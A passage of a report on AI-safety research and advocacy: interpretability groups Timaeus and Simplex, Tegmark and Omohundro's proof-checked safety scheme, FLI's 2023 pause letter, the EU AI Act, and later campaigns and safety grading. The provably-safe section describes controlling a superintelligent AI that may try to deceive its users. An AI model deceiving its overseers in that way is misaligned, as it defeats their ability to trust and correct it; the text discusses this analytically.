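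The results gave less support to the theory's distinctive part. Near the trained model, the loss rose almost exactly with the square of the distance, and allowing for fourth powers typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The estimate therefore measured almost only ordinary curvature, for which machine-learning researchers already had a standard tool, the Fisher information. Ji and colleagues also found no clear gap between directions that mattered and directions that did not, so they counted more of them as they made the measurement more sensitive. The usual way of estimating *λ*, which nudges the weights at random and records the rise in loss, moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed.

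The result casts doubt on earlier estimates for models of this size. It comes from one model on one artificial task, so it does not refute Watanabe's theorem or show that larger models behave the same way. Until someone shows a case where *λ* provides information that curvature does not, Timaeus's methods may be useful more because they measure well than because of the theory behind them.

### Simplex and the geometry of belief

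Paul Riechers and Adam Shai started Simplex in 2024. Riechers, a theoretical physicist, spent five years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to MATS, and turned down a tenure-track post to work on AI. Shai earned his doctorate at Caltech and studied the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford.

In a 2024 fundraising appeal to hire four people, Simplex reported a first donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in early grants through SFF. Its main backer since then seems to be the Astera Institute, a research funder founded by Jed McCaleb, one of SFF's donors. Astera's *AI safety* describes Simplex as its largest effort in that area. Neither organisation publishes the amount of Astera's funding.

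Simplex applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics that began with the study of chaotic systems and deals with what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. Predicting a process can be harder than producing it. For example, a machine that endlessly prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, with output such as 011010010, needs only three internal states. An observer who starts watching at a random moment also has to work out which state the machine is in.

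At first she gives each of the machine's three states a probability of 1/3. Then she sees a 1. One state always prints 1 and another prints the result of a fair coin flip, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from the first. She should now believe with probability 2/3 that the coin flip comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next symbol is another 1, it must have come from the coin flip, and from then on she knows exactly which state the machine is in.

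In general, let *η* be the list of her probabilities for the hidden states, and let *T* be a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while printing the symbol she has just seen. Her new list is *ηT* divided by the sum of its entries. In the theory, "belief state" means only such a list of probabilities and implies nothing about consciousness.

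An observer who has just started watching and one who has just seen 01 both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. Their beliefs still differ, because the second observer knows that a coin flip determines the next symbol and that a 0 follows it. The theory implies that a good predictor will keep what the second observer knows, even if it was trained only to predict the next symbol, because the information will improve later predictions.

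Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C from a process with three hidden states, without giving it the states. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Plotting every belief that an ideal observer could reach produces a fractal of triangles within triangles.

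For each sequence of letters, the researchers recorded 64 numbers from the transformer's last layer and calculated what the ideal observer would believe. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the numbers matched those beliefs. The fractal appeared on this plane. It was missing at the start of training and grew sharper as the transformer learned. It still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

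The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. In this process, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so a transformer that stored only its next prediction would produce the same picture. A more convincing experiment in the same paper used a process that generates two random bits and then a third that depends on both. In that process, many different beliefs lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next predictions (*R*² = 0.31).

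Machine-learning researchers had found something similar before. Transformers trained on the moves of the board game Othello, for example, keep track of the board. But those researchers had guessed what to look for, whereas Shai and colleagues derived the exact shape in advance from the structure of the data. They can also explain the Othello result, since in a game with no hidden information the ideal observer's belief is the position on the board. They hope to explain Tegmark's circle of weekdays in the same way. Computational mechanics has therefore produced slightly more new explanations than singular learning theory, although mostly of toy systems.

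The 2024 experiments involved processes with three to five hidden states, and did not show that the transformer used the belief states it stored. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined part of the mechanism, relating the patterns found inside the network to the limits of attention. A transformer's attention reads earlier symbols in parallel rather than one after another, which limits how it can combine the evidence from them.

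In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned to language models that other organisations had trained on ordinary data. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them invented for the study. Once the models had read enough letters to predict well, linear regression recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from their activity, with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Altering it to match a random belief had no such effect.

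This is much better evidence than the fractal, but has limits that Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. They chose processes that the models could predict and that had distinctive geometry. The largest model's final predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a simple rule based on the last four or five letters. It also remains unclear whether the extra information in the beliefs affects predictions beyond the next letter. Strings of random-looking letters are very different from normal text, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) partly addresses this by hiding a variable in more natural writing. A model in that experiment tracked the probability of each of the variable's values, but the experiment did not establish whether this has anything to do with how models arrange concepts such as weekdays.

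Astera, SFF, Coefficient Giving and an OpenAI-funded grant from the AI Security Institute supported the work of Balcells and colleagues. FLI refuses money from companies like OpenAI. A research group has less reason to refuse it than a campaign does, because other scientists can check the group's experiments, but the money still gives a company some influence over which questions the group studies.

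Both groups' methods work to some degree on models with a few billion parameters, but nobody has published a demonstration on the much larger models that companies now sell. Timaeus wants its engineers to reach about 100 billion parameters. Size is a particular difficulty for Simplex because natural language has so many hidden variables that nobody can calculate the ideal observer's beliefs, and a network would have to store them in some compressed form that the theory does not yet predict. A safety inspector would most want to know whether a model that behaves well has a harmful goal, and neither group has shown that it can find one.

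### Machine-checked proofs of safety

Tegmark has proposed a more ambitious use for interpretability. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only mathematical proof, not understanding or testing an AI system, will give enough assurance against a superintelligence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote the 2008 paper on goal-seeking machines.

Their proposal relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. An AI system then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple, trusted checker verifies the proof line by line. The AI may be far cleverer than its users and may even try to deceive them, but it cannot prove something false. Chips, drones and DNA-synthesis machines would run only programs that came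 with a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify directly. They would use a network to learn how to do a task, use interpretability to extract the method it learned, and rewrite that method as ordinary code. Researchers have extracted simple algorithms from small networks, but nobody has done this for a whole language model. The plan would also require every maker of powerful chips to adopt the same checks, which is a political problem at least as hard as the technical one.

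The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. A programmer can state formally that no one may enter a computer without valid credentials, but nobody can do the same for "don't drive humanity extinct", Tegmark and Omohundro's own example. They reply that many easier problems are worth solving first, such as securing computers, cryptocurrencies and power grids, and that solving these would already make it harder for criminals or an AI to do damage.

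That is a good argument for starting, but it does not answer the objection. The paper also describes AI systems that would design a molecule only if they could prove it safe for people, which would require a formal model of the human body that nobody has. Even with such a model, a proof would apply to the real world only as far as the model was accurate. Tegmark's own 2015 research agenda made this distinction between verification and validity. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related doubt from Ben Goertzel, MIRI's former director of research, that a proof based on current physics might fail when physicists revise their theories.

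The idea has nevertheless attracted government money. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on a similar plan, several times the known grants to Timaeus, Simplex and PIBBSS combined. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, which removes one of the obstacles that Tegmark and Omohundro listed. They wanted people to remain responsible for writing the specification, with help from AI, and that has not become much easier.

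## The 2023 pause letter and the turn to public campaigning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The letter drew far more attention and criticism than FLI's 2015 letter, which had asked only for more research.

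### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all major developers to join a public, verifiable pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to pause. Companies could still sell existing products and work on smaller models. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit compliance.

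FLI also wanted governments to pay for safety research, set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for harm. It published a longer set of policy recommendations on 12 April.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI kept it under embargo for about a week, and someone shared it on social media before FLI was ready. People then added false names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had spoken at FLI's Asilomar conference. FLI began checking each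 new signature, but the false names had already made the letter easier to criticise.

FLI now counts 31,810 signatures. A figure of more than 50,000 also circulated in 2023, but it may have included names that FLI had not yet checked.

### Who signed, and why

Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. So did many of the outsiders, including Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Bart Selman, who had helped lead the sceptical panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

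Musk brought the letter publicity but also suspicion. He had left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018 and incorporated a rival company, xAI, in early March 2023, so he stood to gain if OpenAI stopped. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, which Reuters later corrected to a major donor. According to PC Gamer, the foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021. That would be most of what FLI received that year apart from Vitalik Buterin's tokens, which were worth almost 160 times as much. FLI did not need Musk's money by 2023.

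The signatories had different reasons for signing. Musk feared an existential catastrophe and predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his criticism of deep learning, was more worried about propaganda. He said the letter was imperfect but had the right spirit. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed even though he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt.

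For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their motives. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost nobody had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" but welcomed a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to alert regulators or give companies an excuse to be cautious. The signatories' worries included fraud, job losses and people becoming attached to chatbots.

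This was a student project at MIT without peer review, and its small sample over-represented people at MIT. But it is enough to show that some people signed the letter without expecting AI to escape human control.

### The charge of distraction

The first work in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It argued that language models string together plausible text without understanding it, repeat the prejudices in their training data and use a lot of energy. The four published a reply through Gebru's research institute on 31 March (DAIR (2023)). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought FLI was drawing attention to imaginary "digital minds" and away from exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power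 of a few companies. They wanted laws that forced developers to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them. This was a poor defence, because the sentence concerned AI "with human-competitive intelligence", and Bender and her co-authors had argued that language models do not understand anything. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom FLI also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence.

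FLI answered the main criticism by saying that present and future harms both mattered and that it had supported laws on both. The four critics exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms, since it raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability rules. But the letter did not mention the workers who label training data or the artists whose pictures companies had used without permission.

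*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

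These experiments measured what individuals thought straight after reading a few headlines. Gebru and her colleagues were at least as worried about legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

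In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial sided with the critics and called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it does not settle how to divide attention between an uncertain catastrophe and harms that are already happening.

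### Whether anyone could check a pause

FLI wanted a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. Mitchell objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold.

This suggestion was workable. Training a standard language model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. If one chip does 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 2 × 10^25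 operations needs 25,000 chips for about 93 days. That many chips use more than 10 megawatts, so they are hard to hide.

An inspector who found the chips would still have to find out what they were being used for. A fixed threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation and can improve a finished model with a little more training. Governments adopted computation thresholds anyway. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

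Enforcement was the larger problem. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to observe it. FLI believed the companies would like to slow down if their competitors did too. That is plausible, but this condition made a voluntary pause very unlikely, because each company would have wanted proof that the others had stopped.

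FLI gave conflicting answers about the length of the pause. It told people who feared foreign competition that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but admitted that its proposed reforms would take longer than that. A longer pause would have been more useful but much harder to get. FLI also cited as a precedent the biologists' halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, but those biologists, unlike AI companies, had no products to sell.

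### The charge of advertising

Bender and her co-authors also accused FLI of hype. A product that might threaten civilisation must be very powerful, and customers and investors like powerful products. FLI's evidence that GPT-4 was becoming competitive with people came from OpenAI's own technical report and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so FLI was relying on the companies' descriptions of what they were selling.

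FLI conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be too serious to ignore if it was right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper whose co-authors include Risto Uuk of FLI, offers a different reply, suggesting that ChatGPT caused the rise in interest and investment, and that the investment then caused the concern about existential risk. The timing supports this, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter.

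The letter would also have been an odd advertisement, because it asked governments to stop companies from making their next product. The charge of advertising applies better to executives who kept building the technology they warned about. FLI's description of where AI was heading looks much less exaggerated now than it did in 2023, though that does not make its evidence at the time any better.

### No pause, but plenty of attention

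No laboratory paused because of the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. A year after the letter, FLI noted that companies were investing heavily in the infrastructure to train even larger models.

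The letter was on front pages around the world, but the press was already paying more attention to AI. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found that online coverage of ChatGPT began to rise in January and February 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share that used words for danger, such as risks, warnings or crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

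Two people also classified a sample of the sentences that used such language. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third before ChatGPT to about two-thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but vague warnings about AI roughly doubled too. The study cannot separate the letter's effect from that of other events in those six months. Only the last two months came after the letter, and they also included Geoffrey Hinton's warning.

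Polls found wide support for a pause. On 3 April YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults and found 69% in favour and 13% against, but only after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, showed people arguments for and against a pause and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. That result comes from a list of polls by AI Impacts, the forecasting project that FLI had helped to fund in 2015. The 51% figure is probably closer to what people would think after a public debate, though many of those polled had probably never considered the question before.

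None of these polls shows that the letter changed anyone's mind. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but ChatGPT alone could explain that increase.

### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

FLI was working on European law well before the pause letter. In June 2020 it published an open letter urging the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities and resist industry lobbying. That letter eventually gathered more than 120 signatures. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and policing.

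A model like GPT-3, which can write a poem or sort job applications, has no single intended use, so the draft did not clearly give its developer any duties. If a small firm had used GPT-3 to build a tool for screening job applicants, the firm would have had to show that the training data were suitable and the system accurate, though only OpenAI had the data and could change the model.

In 2021 FLI proposed that the law cover general-purpose systems and put duties on the companies that develop them. Tegmark argued for this at the European Parliament in March 2022. Aguirre and several colleagues also suggested defining a system as general-purpose if it can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for.

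Google and Microsoft wanted the main duties to fall on businesses that put a model to a risky use, because a developer cannot foresee every use. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The companies' argument had some merit, but a hospital using a model cannot inspect its training data, so a sensible law had to give duties to both developers and the organisations that use their models.

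EU member states changed their position several times. A draft from Slovenia, which chaired their negotiations in late 2021, mostly exempted general-purpose systems. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 to cover them. In December 2022 the member states agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with details to follow. They adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it. The Parliament added its own rules for large models in June 2023.

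The most serious opposition to the EU's AI Act came in November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation, when France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the most general models. France and Germany feared that regulation would hold back their promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The negotiators reached a compromise in December. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

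Developers of these models must now keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Some openly available models are exempt from some of these requirements. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The table compares the law with what FLI asked for in the pause letter.

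| FLI's request in 2023 | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| A pause on training the most powerful models | No pause |
| Independent audits | Developers test their own models, but the Commission can carry out an evaluation |
| A dedicated regulator | An AI Office within the Commission |
| Tracking of very capable systems and computing power | Developers must notify the Commission about models above the threshold |
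| Marks on synthetic media | Providers must make synthetic content detectable by machine |
| Liability for harm | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but no new right to compensation |

FLI deserves some of the credit for the rules on general-purpose models, and its claim is unusually strong because it called for them more than a year before ChatGPT made the subject popular. But other groups wanted them too. In April 2023 Gebru joined researchers who urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI, so she and FLI agreed on this law. ChatGPT also contributed a lot to the final rules, because it made it hard for any politician to argue that such models should escape regulation altogether. FLI's main contribution was probably to get the subject into the negotiations early.

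The law is also some evidence against the charge of distraction, because the legislators who added rules for the most powerful models kept the provisions on hiring, policing and other current uses of AI.

### A closed forum in the US Senate

In the United States, senators heard from FLI, but no comparable law followed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private AI Insight Forums in late 2023 to educate senators about the technology. Tegmark attended the second, on 24 October. So did the investor Marc Andreessen, who had argued in a manifesto the week before that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, attended a later forum on catastrophic risks.

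In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap based on the private meetings. They supported spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research but left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety. The meetings suited senators who wanted to learn about AI, but produced no public commitments that anyone could hold them to.

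FLI also took up narrower causes. In October 2023 it and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter proposing three US policies to address both present and future harms. In January 2024 FLI began a campaign against deepfakes, or realistic fake images and recordings, with partners that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. That April Tegmark briefed members of a House task force on the subject. Whether or not FLI was responding to its critics, it was now campaigning against a harm that people already suffered. The campaign also gave it allies with little interest in superintelligence.

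### How much the letter caused

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist passages but shared its central concern, and called for an international summit on AI. FLI says that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to press governments to apply UNESCO's own AI ethics principles sooner. Italy's data-protection authority was acting separately, under privacy law, when it blocked ChatGPT only days after the letter appeared.

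Hinton, whose research had helped make deep learning possible, had not signed the pause letter. He announced on 1 May that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said the progress of recent chatbots had changed his mind. His warning was harder to dismiss than FLI's because he was criticising his own life's work, as the atomic scientists had done.

On 30 May Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had defended FLI's letter in March, but this statement proposed no policy, so the heads of the leading companies could sign it without agreeing to stop anything. CJR's *Q&A* (2023)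 quotes Hendrycks's explanation that the organisers did not want to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". FLI's letter may have made the statement less shocking and shown its organisers what to leave out, but Hinton's resignation and the companies' support probably mattered more to its success.

Politicians often found the shorter statement more useful. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023.

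The steps that led to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park also began before the letter. The government announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March and gave it £100 million in April. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced the summit two weeks later. The clearest link with FLI is Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter and became the taskforce's chair in June. The taskforce concentrated on safety under him and later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

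At Bletchley in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". ChatGPT would almost certainly have led governments to discuss AI that year without FLI's letter. The letter more plausibly affected what they discussed, because few politicians had previously treated slowing AI development as an option. Even so, the signatories agreed only to study the risks and meet again, and did not call for a pause.

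## Campaigns, allies and opponents, 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted the ban to stay in place until there was a scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and strong public support for building it. The 2023 pause letter had called for a six-month halt to all training runs beyond GPT-4. The new statement did not cover ordinary AI products, but it set no end date for the ban.

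### A ban with two conditions

The signatories interpreted the statement differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because FLI defined neither condition for lifting the ban. A small minority could keep it in force for ever if consensus requires nearly every AI researcher to agree, but it could end within years if a report from a few national academies is enough.

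The ban would also be harder to enforce than the pause. An inspector could have compared the computation used in a training run with that used for GPT-4, but enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires predicting what a system will be able to do before it exists. To deal with this, MIRI has proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

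Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, calls this plan tyranny. The word is a poor description of data centre inspections, since governments already inspect nuclear plants, but a fairer complaint about limits on what scientists may study, which would restrict freedom much more than anything FLI asked for in 2023.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, and Yoshua Bengio both signed this one. Other early signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the couple. FLI counted more than 15,000 signatures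 on the first day and later tens of thousands. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

FLI released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. According to a summary posted under plex's forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

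Sampling error in a poll of this size is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters much more. The 64% combines people who want proof of safety with people who want no superhuman AI at all, so the poll doesn't measure support for FLI's position separately. The 5% depends on FLI's description of the status quo as "unregulated" development, which few people would choose for anything powerful, even if they liked the products.

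### Churches, unions and both parties

In late January 2026 FLI brought church leaders, trade unionists, progressive campaigners and supporters of President Trump together in New Orleans. The result was a declaration, published on 4 March, that rejects a "race to replace" people, first in creative and caring work and then in most jobs and decisions (Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it contains 34 principles under five headings:

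- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentration of power
- protecting the human experience, including childhood, family and community
- human agency and liberty
- corporate accountability

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists endorsers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. It also lists the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

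In 2015 FLI sought support from AI researchers, because it wanted more research on safety and only they could do it. It invited them to a beach hotel and kept journalists out. By 2025 it wanted laws, but AI researchers have few votes, and many of the best known work for the companies that FLI wants to restrict. Churches and unions can reach voters who have never heard of Max Tegmark, and the teachers' union alone has about 1.8 million members.

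FLI had also seen such an alliance win in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Technology companies had supported the measure, while Bannon and other conservatives opposed it alongside Democrats, child-safety groups and many state officials. A campaign by scientists or the left alone could hardly have persuaded nearly every Republican senator.

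The new allies have affected what FLI works on. In March 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. That month Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, told state agencies to work with FLI against harm from AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. FLI staff were to help produce a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, which is useful work but has little to do with superintelligence.

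In 2023, critics said that FLI's warnings about extinction would distract people from present harms. By 2026, FLI was using concern about present harms to build support for action on extinction. Jaan Tallinn had similarly hoped that climate change would draw people to AI risk. But FLI's allies may not look beyond the harms they already cared about. A teachers' union, for example, has an obvious interest in a law on chatbots for children, but may not use its influence to support a treaty about superintelligence.

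Principles are also easier to agree on than laws. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for users' control of their data, endorsed the declaration but said some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". Unions and libertarian conservatives are likely to disagree about those provisions when someone drafts a bill.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten voters backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February and asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. This format forces people to take a side, so it exaggerates how firmly they hold their views. The poll also leaves out cost, and a voter who prefers human oversight to none might feel differently if oversight meant more expensive medicine or a slower economy.

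### How FLI grades the companies

While it campaigned for limits on AI companies, FLI also graded them in its AI Safety Index, which it publishes twice a year. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the index as impartial and says it is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI selected nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. FLI's staff collected model reports, policies, research and test results until 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and FLI averaged the grades, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Grades range from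 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. It led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI scored 2.54 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C overall. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, fell from fourth to seventh and failed with 0.65. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral also failed, with 0.47 and 0.33. No company got an A in any domain.

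The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models passed certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI had published the index since late 2024, but reputational pressure had not been enough to make the companies keep these promises.

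An obvious objection is that FLI should not grade companies it campaigns against, since it asks governments to restrict them while calling its assessment impartial. Bad grades also help its campaign by suggesting that companies cannot regulate themselves. FLI's main safeguards are that outsiders award the grades, most of the evidence is public, and companies can supply information through the survey. Five of eight companies did so for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) explains how FLI chose the indicators and companies.

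These safeguards protect the grading better than the steps before it. If all seven experts grade a company, one of them can move its average by at most 4/7, or about 0.57. Even one expert as biased as possible for Anthropic and against SpaceXAI could not account for the 2.01 gap between them. But FLI selects the experts, the questions and the evidence, and a panel selected by the industry might grade every company higher. The order of the companies is therefore more reliable than their grades. FLI could reduce the problem by letting a university or a standards body appoint the panel.

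The index also rewards disclosure, because the experts do not inspect what happens inside companies. A firm with good practices would do badly if it published little, which may partly explain the low scores of DeepSeek and Mistral. Excellent documents might also earn a high score for a firm with poor practices.

### Super PACs, subpoenas and donors

The industry began organising against regulation before FLI published its call for a ban. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its main backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million that year, more than twenty times what FLI spent on marketing and communications.

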